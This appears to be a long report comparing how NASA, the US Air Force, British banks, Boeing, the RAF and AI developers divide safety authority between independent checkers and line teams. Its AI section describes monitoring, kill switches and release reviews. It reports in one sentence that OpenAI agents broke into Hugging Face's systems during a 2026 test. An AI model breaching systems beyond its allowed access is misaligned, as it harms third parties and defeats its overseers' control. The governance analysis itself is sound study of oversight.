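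Michael Griffin became head of NASA in April 2005. After Discovery's flight, he and the Chief Engineer began moving technical authority into the existing engineering organizations at NASA's field centers. A new Chief Engineer, Christopher Scolese, arrived at the end of October and was to review the revised design before NASA put it into effect. The old and new arrangements coexisted for a while in 2006.

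The new arrangement had no warrant holders. As NASA describes it, the Chief Engineer delegates authority over a program to a center's engineering director, and the agency's chief of safety delegates authority to the center's safety director. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* (2007), a set of slides, shows that by September 2007 NASA was training its staff in new rules that still defined technical authority as independent oversight of programs. The tank waiver described earlier follows this arrangement.

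NASA's stated reasons concerned technical skill and clear responsibilities more than careless engineers. The agency thought it lacked broad technical expertise, so it created senior posts for technical fellows, with pay comparable to executive managers'. Fellows would maintain standards, run workshops and work on difficult problems in their disciplines, but would hold no technical authority. Including system safety engineering among the planned disciplines could have raised the standing of a field that many NASA engineers had long looked down on.

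The change also moved requirements from individual warrant holders to the organizations responsible for each discipline. This gave authority to technical experts who did the projects' work, as well as to the chief engineers, and NASA hoped it would remove any ambiguity about who was technically responsible. That is close to an argument about ownership, since an engineering department that both sets the standard for tanks and designs them has little excuse for treating safety as somebody else's concern. But NASA did not claim to have found that designers took less care under warrant holders, and it would have had little chance to find out because the warrant system was so new.

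Most of the friction was over who controlled which requirements. In May 2006 Griffin complained in an e-mail to NASA executives that some people on the institutional side, which included the centers' engineering organizations, believed they owned "all requirements". He insisted they had no say over what a mission had to achieve. They could tell a program manager that she was making a poor choice, and she should listen, but the decision belonged to her and her superiors. The administrator's office could overrule them, but he thought that should be "a big deal". By the time he wrote, NASA had already decided to drop the warrants, so this dispute can't explain that decision.

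In an earlier e-mail, from April 2006, Griffin set out what each party had to certify before a flight. For the tank, the technical authority would certify that a safety factor of 1.5 was enough for safe operation. The program manager would certify that the tank met it, and the safety organization would certify that she had complied. The first certification covers a different question from the other two, so the technical authority and the program have less opportunity to leave the same job to each other. The program manager and the safety staff both vouch for the test result, so if anyone relaxes because someone else is checking, it will probably be one of them.

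NASA Inspector General Robert Cobb was more worried about the technical authority's independence than about engineers' ownership of safety. In his office's report *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005), he wrote that the original plan had already posed some risks to independence. If the new design relied on center directors to provide that independence, he warned, the authority might not be what the Columbia board had envisioned. The directors would have to stick strictly to their engineering responsibilities and avoid the informal chains of command that had contributed to the accident.

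NASA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had also kept its own arrangement for the shuttle's safety staff, without the direct funding or direct reporting that the board had recommended. The office recommended that NASA's chief of safety at least demonstrate that oversight was healthy, sustainable and independent. NASA agreed and promised wider audits, including a review of how safety reporting worked.

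The inspector general's concern resembles what had happened years earlier to the shuttle's safety review panel, which lost its independence as program representatives gradually took it over. In 2006, however, NASA kept technical authority outside the programs' chain of command and moved it closer to working engineers. If critics of separation are right, this should have helped preserve engineers' ownership of safety. It may also have made it harder for a center's engineers to refuse programs' waivers, if the inspector general was right, because the center's director has to look after its relations with those programs.

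### Looking for a comparison

NASA's trial is more relevant than experiments with students at screens because it involved working engineers whose mistakes could kill a crew. But too much else changed at the same time to isolate the authority's effect. NASA grounded its shuttles, gained a new administrator and set up the Engineering and Safety Center. It was also preparing to retire the shuttle and start work on a successor. The inspector general warned in 2005 that moving engineers and their attention to the new program could make shuttle flights riskier. If designers' work had worsened over the next few years, the loss of experienced colleagues would have been as plausible a cause as the technical authority.

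Accident counts wouldn't settle the matter either. By early 2006 the shuttle had flown 114 missions and lost two crews, or one in every 57 missions. If a reform doubled that risk, the chance of ten flights in a row without a loss would fall only from about 84 percent to about 70 percent. Ten safe flights would therefore be very weak evidence of whether engineers had become more or less careful.

The warrant system is a particularly weak test of whether engineers lose knowledge, because designers don't forget how their parts fail in a few months, especially if they are still doing the analysis. The later arrangement lasted much longer, but it kept authority closer to engineering than the warrants had. Even if engineers' ownership remained strong under it, critics could reasonably reply that NASA had already adopted part of their remedy.

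The change did allow a better comparison, because in 2006 each center drew up its own plan for implementing the new technical authority. Some may have kept their technical authorities closer to design teams than others did. A researcher could have compared the quality of the designs each center's engineers submitted for review before and after the change. If quality had fallen only where the authority was more distant, that would have been evidence that separation diluted engineers' ownership of safety.

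## What happened in other industries when safety checks were separated or handed back?

Organizations outside NASA have also moved safety checks, and some have handed them back to the people who do the work. The US Air Force cut its oversight of rocket contractors in the 1990s, and in about 2019 Boeing planned to let mechanics approve more of their own work. British banks and the British military had separate checkers, but inquiries after serious failures found that the checkers had done little good. All four cases involve working professionals and real losses, but in each, other things changed at the same time.

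### Where the launch figures come from

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 2.9 percent of Air Force launches failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches, and credited the Aerospace Corporation's checks with the difference. Its only source is a briefing on launch risk that Joe Tomei gave in September 2002 at a forum held, according to the Board's note, at the Aerospace Corporation itself. The Board doesn't say which years or how many launches the figures cover, or what counted as a failure.

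These details matter because rockets fly rarely. One failure in 34 launches is 2.9 percent, and six in 41 is 14.6 percent. If those were the real counts, one more failure would double the military rate. If the two groups were equally reliable, the military would still have at most one of the seven failures about 9 percent of the time by chance.

Launch records allow a rough check. *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (Chang, 2001) lists American launches by rocket and year. The table adds up its counts for the 1990s.

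| Rocket | Launches, 1990–99 | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | 38 | 5 | 13% |
| Atlas | 63 | 3 | 5% |
| Delta | 85 | 4 | 5% |
| Athena, Conestoga and Pegasus | 35 | 7 | 20% |

Titan carried the Air Force's heaviest satellites and failed almost as often as the commercial launches in the Board's comparison. One of its four commercial flights failed, but so did about 12 percent of the others. The Aerospace Corporation also worked on Titan, and in 2003 it briefed the Board on what its verification had contributed to managing the rocket's risks. Four Titan failures would fit the Board's military failure rate of 2.9 percent for the decade only if the government had made about 138 military launches and had no failures on any other rocket. The Board's figure therefore probably covers a different period or only some of the launches. The U.S. Air Force's *Titan 4 failures blamed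 on engineering, workmanship* (1999) puts historical launch reliability at 94 to 95 percent, which implies a failure rate about twice the Board's.

The two groups also flew different rockets. Chang points out that new commercial rockets such as Athena, Conestoga and Pegasus failed on early flights, as government rockets had in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The Air Force mostly flew designs with a long record. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) described SpaceX's Falcon 9, which carried a military navigation satellite in 2018, as the first newly certified rocket for the Air Force in 20 years.

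A fairer comparison is between military and commercial flights of the same rocket, and Atlas comes closest to allowing this. Eleazer's *Launch failures* reports that General Dynamics lost one commercial Atlas in each of 1991, 1992 and 1993. Those losses match the only three Atlas failures in Chang's count for the decade. They are weak evidence for government oversight, because if half of the 63 Atlas flights were commercial, all three failures would fall on commercial flights by chance one time in eight. Atlas also flew 45 times without a failure from 1994 to 1999, under a new owner that was selling it commercially.

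A failure rate near 3 percent doesn't by itself point to independent verification either. In 2024, 8 of 259 orbital launches worldwide failed, which is also 3 percent (Slingshot, *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses*, 2025).

### Three failures in nine months

The Air Force's own history is better evidence, because the service cut and later restored its oversight of one rocket. In the 1990s the government handed much of the responsibility for military space systems to contractors. The task force report *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* describes this as a change from "oversight" to "insight", the same change NASA made with its main shuttle contractor.

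Leveson reports in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that from 1994 the Titan program office cut its support for monitoring software development and testing by half. The office had no permanent staff for the software of Centaur, Titan's upper stage, because it considered that software mature and stable.

Three Titan IV missions then failed between August 1998 and April 1999, at a cost of nearly $3 billion. Eleazer describes what went wrong:

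- In August 1998 a short circuit reset the guidance system, and the rocket broke up. It had a long history of wiring problems, which people had overlooked to keep to the schedule.
- On 9 April 1999 an upper stage failed to separate properly because somebody had wrapped too much tape around a connector. Photographs from before the launch clearly showed the tape.
- On 30 April 1999 a rocket put a Milstar communications satellite into a useless orbit because its guidance software contained a wrong number. Flight simulations had shown that something was amiss.

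In all three cases there were signs of trouble before launch. Leveson adds that engineers at the launch site noticed the problem with the Milstar rocket's software and reported it to the manufacturer in Denver, where nobody seems to have taken it seriously. On launch day the software showed a rotation rate of zero when it should have registered the Earth's rotation, but nobody was assigned to monitor that reading.

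These failures support the case for separation, because people had found at least some of the flaws and managers allowed the flights to go ahead anyway. They are also some evidence against the idea that removing a checker makes engineers more careful. The Air Force gave its contractors more responsibility and removed many of the people who double-checked their work, and the contractors' engineers did not compensate for the lost checks.

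But it isn't clear that any engineer had been given ownership of the software development process. Investigators of the Milstar loss could not identify one person in charge of all of it. According to Leveson, several people each did part of the work and fully understood only that part. It may be more accurate to say that the Air Force removed a checker without having made anyone responsible for the whole process.

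Leveson's *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) examined five spacecraft losses, including Milstar's. According to a blog summary of the paper, no one outside the quality assurance department seems to have had clearly defined responsibility for safety in any of the five programs. That finding helps the case of those who criticize separation. If the engineers thought safety was the quality assurance department's job, cutting oversight would not have changed their minds.

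Reduced oversight was also only one of several changes. Air Force Space Command took over the launch centers in 1990 and wanted to run them with "operational" staff instead of engineers. Eleazer recalls one commander saying a history major should be able to run a launch. The end of the Cold War shrank the whole service, and the command was trying to launch four Titan IVs in less than a year. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported large staff cuts at the Lockheed Martin unit that made Titan. According to the journalist Graham Warwick, a review team led by Thomas Young, a former aerospace executive, found that an "inappropriate emphasis on cost" had contributed to the company's launch failures. Engineers who are short-staffed and behind schedule may miss a taped connector no matter how responsible they feel for safety.

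Eleazer also blames the decade's commercial failures on the rocket companies' decision not to replace government oversight with their own "second set of eyes". In 1990 a commercial Titan failed to deliver its satellite because someone had miswired it, and he thinks a government inspector would almost certainly have spotted the mistake. That is plausible, but he is judging with hindsight. The taped connector was on a military rocket, yet nobody acted on the photographs.

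The reviews that followed recommended both stronger checks and stronger ownership. The Air Force's review, led by the retired general Larry Welch, called for more government oversight and clear accountability for mission success. Young's team recommended "truly independent" verification and more accountability for engineers over the hardware and software in their own areas (Lockheed Martin, 1999). Boeing (1999) reported that, after its new Delta III rocket had failed twice, its own review committee recommended more independent mission assurance and that the committee's recommendations also covered engineering accountability.

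Military launches then became more reliable. By 2021 the main launch program had 78 successful launches in a row. At the Air Force's earlier failure rate of 5 to 6 percent, the chance of such a run would have been about 1 or 2 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

However, the Air Force had also retired Titan IV and replaced it with two new rockets, Atlas V and Delta IV. A RAND-supported expert panel counted 14 successful flights of these rockets by 2006, although the largest Delta IV missed its intended orbit on a demonstration flight, which Chang would have counted as a failure. Since oversight and the rockets changed in the same few years, we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

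### Three lines of defence

Suppose a bank's property team wants to lend £200 million to a developer. Most large banks divide responsibility for such a risk among three "lines of defence". The property team is the first line and owns the risk that the developer won't repay. The second line is a risk department, which sets limits and can challenge the loan. The third is internal audit, which checks that both are doing their jobs. The lenders may earn bonuses for new business, so they have the same kind of conflict as a program manager with a launch date.

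Many British banks used the "three lines of defence" system before the financial crisis of 2008, and the state had to rescue several of them. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after traders were caught rigging the Libor interest rate, published its final report, *Changing Banking for Good*. It concluded that the system had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security", blurred responsibility and diluted accountability, and that much of the work had become box-ticking.

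The Commission's conclusion is very close to the claim that separate safety staff dilute ownership. It relied on testimony and the history of banks that had got into trouble, and did not compare them with banks organized differently. Cheap credit, low capital and large bonuses also encouraged reckless lending, and would have done so however many lines of defence the banks had.

The Commission also complained that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. A lender can overrule a low-status risk officer and still feel reassured that the risk department has seen the loan. The bank then suffers whatever harm comes from diluting responsibility, with little check on its lending.

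To address both complaints, the Commission wanted banks to protect the independence of their heads of risk, compliance and audit, and to assign important responsibilities to named senior people. The second idea became the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect in 2016. When a bank breaks the rules, regulators can now act against the manager responsible for that area if he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

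Research on American banks is more favourable to a separate risk department. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed bank holding companies (firms that own banks) organized risk management. They combined it into an index of how strong and independent each risk function was, based partly on whether the chief risk officer is a senior executive and how that officer's pay compares with the chief executive's.

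Companies that scored high on the index in 2006 had less downside risk during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed companies from 2000 to 2008, mainly comparing each company with itself in other years to allow for lasting differences between companies. They found that companies still had less risk when their score was higher. In a later version covering 1995 to 2010, they found that a higher score in one period was followed by lower tail risk, meaning less exposure to rare but very large losses. A higher score also went with a higher return on assets, so caution does not seem to have reduced profits.

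The result doesn't prove that a strong risk department makes a bank safer. A board that becomes more cautious might both promote its risk officer and cut back on dangerous loans. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for this, but they could not assign strong and weak risk departments to banks at random.

Some lenders may have become less careful because a powerful risk department was watching. But if these departments caused the companies as a whole to take less risk, any loss of care didn't outweigh the benefit. The study doesn't measure how carefully lenders examined their own loans, so it doesn't show whether they became less careful.

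The Commission's findings conflict less with the American study's than they first seem to, because the index gives higher scores for the kind of status that the Commission found missing in British banks. A bank with a large risk department that nobody respected could claim to have three lines of defence and still score poorly on the index.

### Boeing's argument from ownership

On an aircraft assembly line, separate quality inspectors examine and sign off many of the jobs that mechanics do. In about 2019, Boeing planned to drop many of these inspections. It argued that mechanics should get the work right the first time and take responsibility for its quality, and that better tools, such as wrenches that record how tightly they have fastened a bolt, would help them do so.

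The union that represented both mechanics and inspectors objected, saying that Boeing planned to eliminate about 900 inspectors' jobs over two years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, also looked into the removed inspections, and Boeing later restored some of them. Neither the company nor the union was neutral, since Boeing stood to save money and the union stood to lose members.

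Even if Boeing's motives were good, its reasoning had a weakness, because a job in which inspectors find few faults may still need inspection. Mechanics may be working carefully partly because they expect an inspector. Inspectors may also be finding little because they have come to trust the mechanics, as the second checkers did in Cymek's experiments. Boeing could have tested this by removing inspections for some jobs, keeping them for similar ones, and having somebody re-examine a sample of both without warning.

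On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills the opening for an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's staff could repair rivets, and had closed it without the bolts.

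The evidence that inspection cuts caused the accident is weak. Boeing said afterward that it had 20 percent more inspectors for its commercial aircraft than in 2019. More importantly, its rules required workers to record the removal of a part like this, but nobody did. The record would have led to an inspection once the plug was back in place. Even a full staff of inspectors could have overlooked the missing bolts because they had no record that anyone had touched the plug.

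Investigators found that only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had ever opened a door plug, and he was on vacation. A mechanic who felt responsible for the plug might have checked the bolts anyway, but even willing mechanics can't take over an inspector's job if they don't know how the part works or what paperwork it needs. In 2025, the safety board concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight its workers needed to follow the removal procedure. It also criticized the FAA's oversight.

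Boeing had also been through two fatal 737 MAX crashes, a long grounding and a pandemic, and had lost many experienced workers. Any of these could have contributed to the door plug failure, so it would be poor evidence about the inspection plan even if no record were missing.

Regulators mostly responded by tightening outside control. The FAA audited Boeing's production, found many failures to follow manufacturing controls and limited how many 737 MAXs Boeing could build each month. A separate expert panel, which Congress had ordered after the two crashes, reported in February 2024. It had not investigated the door plug, but it found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. The panel also examined the Boeing employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, and concluded that a change in their reporting lines had made retaliation against them harder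 but not impossible.

### Nimrod and the duty holders

Many people were officially responsible for checking the safety of the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official Nimrod Review, published in October 2009. He thought the aircraft's safety case, a documented argument that it was safe to fly, had been the best chance to catch the danger. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

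BAE, the project team and QinetiQ each let the others down. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE presented the job as finished when it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The project team did not supervise the work properly, and QinetiQ failed to do its job as independent adviser. People at all three organizations assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

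This is probably the best real example of the danger that critics of separation describe. The engineers at BAE knew that the customer and an independent adviser would look at their work, the customer knew that experts had written it, and the adviser knew that both of the others were involved, so each may have relied on the others. But they also shared a belief that the aircraft was safe, which could have led to equally careless work at a single organization with no checkers. We can't tell from the review which explanation is right.

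Haddon-Cave also blamed a reorganization that began with a defence review in 1998. The ministry made deep cuts in spending on aircraft support and moved from organizing by engineering function to organizing by project. The leader of the Nimrod project team was responsible for cost and delivery as well as airworthiness. The Columbia board had criticized the same combination of duties in the shuttle program, and Haddon-Cave compared the two accidents. Too little separation between airworthiness and project management may therefore have harmed the Nimrod as much as too many checkers did.

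In 2010 Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority, which writes the safety rules for military flying and audits whether people follow them. The authority is independent of those who buy and operate the aircraft, although it is part of the same ministry.

The other change was to name "duty holders" in the chain of command that operates the aircraft. These are commanders at three levels, up to the head of the service, each personally answerable for the risk to life from the flying under their control. They must keep that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they can't, they must refer the risk to a more senior duty holder or stop the flying.

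If the tank that burst at 1.4 had been on a British military aircraft, the project team's engineers would have had to explain to the duty holder what might happen. The duty holder could not have left the matter to the Military Aviation Authority, because it does not take over the risk. At NASA, a technical authority would have ruled on the waiver.

A duty holder has missions to fly, so they may be tempted to accept too much risk. But someone else has to keep the support contract within budget, and the regulator can audit the duty holder. It is hard to establish whether this has made British military flying safer, because the aircraft and the work they did changed between the periods before and after the reform. The last of the RAF's Nimrods left service within two years of the review, the air force shrank, and Britain ended its combat operations in Afghanistan in 2014.

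### Where the cases agree and conflict

The inquiries into the Titan failures, the British banks and the Nimrod all recommended both stronger outside checks and clearer responsibility for named insiders. None of them thought an organization had to choose between the two. That agreement is worth something, but it may partly reflect the fact that inquiries begin after both the people doing the work and the people checking it have failed, so there is nearly always something to improve on each side. An organization that does well with strong ownership and hardly any checkers doesn't get an inquiry, and investigators may not hear of it. The Columbia board, for example, might not have known about Naval Reactors if NASA had not already been studying it.

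The cases also show that a weak checker can give other people false reassurance, because they believe a check is happening when it really isn't. QinetiQ was independent but did not scrutinize enough, and British risk officers had a place on the organization chart but too little status.

The evidence conflicts on how checkers affect everyone else. The banking commission believed that extra lines of defence had diluted responsibility, and the Nimrod safety case is consistent with that. But there is no sign that the Air Force's contractors took more care after the government cut its oversight, as they should have if removing checkers simply reversed the dilution. Dilution may be harder to undo than to cause, because an engineer who has stopped analysing hazards when someone else does it won't necessarily start again when that person's job disappears, and may no longer know how. Organizations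 also tend to remove checkers when money is short, which is when the remaining engineers have the least time to take over the work.

Industries disagree most sharply over who should accept a risk. The Columbia board wanted outsiders to decide on every waiver. Britain's military reform left the decision with commanders in the operating chain, because a person who has to answer for a risk has good reason to understand it. Banks fall in between, since lenders own the risk but a strong risk department can stop a loan. Nobody has compared these arrangements on the same kind of work. The British approach seems better suited to preserving ownership, but it depends on the commander learning of the danger in time. On the Nimrod aircraft, the people best placed to find the danger had not finished looking for it.

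## How do AI developers divide safety between dedicated teams and the teams that build models?

At the leading AI developers, most of which have had dedicated safety teams, specialists do much of the safety testing, which corresponds to hazard analysis in the shuttle program. But the people who decide whether to release a model usually also answer for research or products, so most of the safety authority remains with line management.

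*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the usual parts of developers' policies. The policies differ in what happens when an overseer objects.

### From a test result to a release

In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a model three weeks before its planned release. The model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, so the company has added safeguards to block such requests. A tester gets past them after two days of trying. Somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, as with the tank that burst at 1.4.

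Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group receives the test results and an account of the safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes this group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to disrupt work as little as possible while still reducing the risk.

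OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster", so the group's objection doesn't stop anything by itself. At NASA, a technical authority's refusal of a waiver binds the program unless the program manager appeals to higher management and wins. The head of either organization can have the last word.

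The group isn't very independent either. The leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. A member who objected to several launches might worry about not being reappointed, although this doesn't show that anyone has kept quiet for that reason.

OpenAI's board has more formal power because it can reverse the leadership's decisions. OpenAI (2025) also gives the board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns. When OpenAI (2024) announced this committee, chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors leading it. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee's first recommendation after a 90-day review was independent governance. Altman left the committee, and the computer scientist Zico Kolter became its chair.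 But a board committee that meets occasionally mostly learns what staff choose to tell it, much as the shuttle's outside reviewers did.

Under the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, internal experts assess the company's models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Risk Reports come out only every three to six months, so many releases fall between them, but the officer also has to approve relevant release decisions. For the biology model, that approval might work like a veto. The procedure has no rule for cases in which the officer and the chief executive disagree.

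Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the Risk Report after the decision. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would eventually elect most of its board.

Both bodies have to approve a Risk Report in advance if Anthropic relies heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same danger. A company that is falling behind has a strong incentive to believe this, so the rule takes authority away from managers where competition is most likely to distort their judgement. The rule is probably the closest either company's policy comes to the Columbia board's proposal on waivers. OpenAI would also consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system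 with weaker ones. It promises that it would do so only if overall risk didn't rise meaningfully, that it would admit the change publicly and that it would stay more protective than the competitor, but it doesn't require a separate body to approve the change.

The two companies divide the main safety jobs as follows.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the risk thresholds | Leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust |
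| Testing models | Preparedness and other safety teams | Internal subject experts |
| Deciding on a release | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approval from above | Board can reverse a decision | Board and trust must approve when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role |
| Checking that staff follow the policy | Safety Advisory Group and the head of the safety organization | Internal reviews, plus an outside review about once a year |

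### Safety officers who also lead research

Anthropic has given the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to two of its co-founders, both senior scientists. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Senior scientists understand how the models work, and researchers would find it hard to dismiss them as administrators. Naval Reactors similarly relies on engineers who know the plant. But a chief science officer who judges the risk of the company's models may be judging research he helped to direct, a problem similar to the one faced by the chief of the shuttle safety division in Houston.

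Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and any complaint about the officer must also go to a board member. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report, which gives people outside the safety teams a chance to notice a weak argument, although each of them might assume that someone else will read the report closely.

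Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has committees decide whether to release models that have reached a dangerous level of capability. Its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* allows general release only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. The company named several councils that might make this judgment. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief scientist for artificial general intelligence, led one of them in 2025, and the chief operating officer co-chaired another. Here too, the people judging safety had other senior jobs in the company.

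Google DeepMind separates part of its testing from model development. According to its technical reports on the Gemini models, staff outside the development team run "assurance evaluations" to inform release decisions. The developers learn the main findings but don't see the individual test questions, so they can't adjust the model to pass them. As a result, they also learn less about exactly how their model fails.

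*Frontier AI Framework* (2025) describes Meta's arrangement more loosely. Internal and outside experts contribute to an assessment of the model, and senior decision-makers review it. This gives the decision to senior people but leaves open whether they are also responsible for the product.

### Stopping a model during training

An AI model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks largely by themselves) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A launch review would have come too late to prevent that, so the power to stop work during research matters more for AI models than it did for most of the shuttle's parts.

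OpenAI shares the power to pause work between safety staff and researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes software that monitors models as they work and reports likely violations of critical security boundaries to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Researchers therefore can't leave alerts entirely to the safety team. But three teams that receive the same alert may each wait for another to act, and the deadline helps only if a specific person is responsible for meeting it.

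OpenAI has also built a central control that stops a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it operates through the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to add a shut-off to the job. Researchers may take less care over their own shut-offs because the central one exists. That seems a reasonable trade if the central control is very reliable, but somebody still has to notice that the model is doing something wrong and give the order.

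OpenAI now requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The 2025 framework required the group to review every covered release. The new wording may only reflect the larger number of reviews, many of them minor, but it leaves unclear who conducts the reviews that the group doesn't see.

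OpenAI was also changing its safety rules. In 2025 it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the higher of the framework's two danger levels. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and referred readers to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra, but its leaders were revising the rules while deciding how to apply them to their most important product. The shuttle program had a similar freedom to adjust its own standards.

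### Teams that companies broke up

Several companies have closed dedicated safety teams and said the work would continue closer to the people who build the products. This is a form of embedding, which means placing safety specialists in product teams, under those teams' managers.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. It had about 30 people in 2020. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, a reorganization in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, and Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023. John Montgomery, the executive who explained the reorganization to the team, said more of the work would move into individual product teams. He also said Microsoft's top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

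Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which wrote company-wide rules. The company said it had increased the number of people in that office and in product teams who were accountable for applying its principles. Former members of the ethics team said that product teams often couldn't tell how the principles applied to their work, and that the ethics team's job had been to show them. If they were right, Microsoft gave its product engineers more responsibility for safety while removing some of the people who could have taught them how to carry it out.

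In November 2023, Meta broke up the Responsible AI team it had formed in 2019. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its core products. Earlier press reports had described a team with little autonomy that had to negotiate at length with other departments before its proposals could be carried out. Embedding its members in other groups may well have been an improvement, because a specialist who sits with the designers can at least comment on a design while it is still easy to change.

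The best-known dedicated safety team was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which mainly did research. In 2023 the company divided safety work among teams roughly by how far ahead they looked. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes one team for existing products such as ChatGPT, the Preparedness team for the most capable new models, and Superalignment for future systems far more intelligent than people. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a record of the framework adopted that December, shows that the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group oversaw safety measures.

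Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate its members more deeply across its research. Leike, by contrast, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

Safety researchers at AI companies need computing power to run experiments on models, so it is a large part of a safety team's budget. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the Superalignment problem over four years. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports Leike's claim that the company had not kept this promise. It adds that Altman reaffirmed the 20 percent figure in August 2024, but applied it to safety work across the whole company. OpenAI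 could meet that broader promise by running filters on ChatGPT, without giving more computing power to research on future systems. NASA's safety staff had similarly depended on programs for money.

OpenAI later broke up more teams, though for different stated reasons. Its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. OpenAI reassigned the other members. Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, which had explained the company's mission to staff and the public. It called the change a routine reorganization. Neither case is good evidence about embedding safety work in the teams that build models, since that wasn't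 OpenAI's main stated reason for either change.

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI gave roughly that reason for the earlier closures, which is close to what critics of separate safety organizations recommend. The companies may have believed it. But Microsoft was also cutting jobs and under pressure to ship, and Leike said his team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power. Boeing's plan to let mechanics approve more of their own work raised the same difficulty, because a company that wants to save money or move faster can conveniently make an argument about ownership.

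These closures returned little safety authority to line managers, because the teams had never had the final say over releases. Microsoft's team gave advice, Meta's had to negotiate, and Superalignment did research. We can therefore learn more from the closures about moving specialists than about moving the power to refuse a launch. A count of the safety problems in the work product teams submitted for review, before and after the change, would have been much better evidence of whether moving the specialists helped than the public explanations were.

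An embedded specialist knows more about the product than she did on a separate team, but she may also risk more by objecting to it. Suppose one of Meta's specialists thinks a product should wait for another month of tests. In the new arrangement, the manager who has to meet the launch date may also write the specialist's appraisal.

### Engineers moved and a model held back

In August 2026 Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Because these engineers know how the products work, they probably start with knowledge that a newly hired security department would lack. But their former teammates may now regard security as the job of those 150 people. The effect depends on whether the engineers fix problems for the product teams or with them. Either way, the move adds labour but does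 not change who has the authority to release a model.

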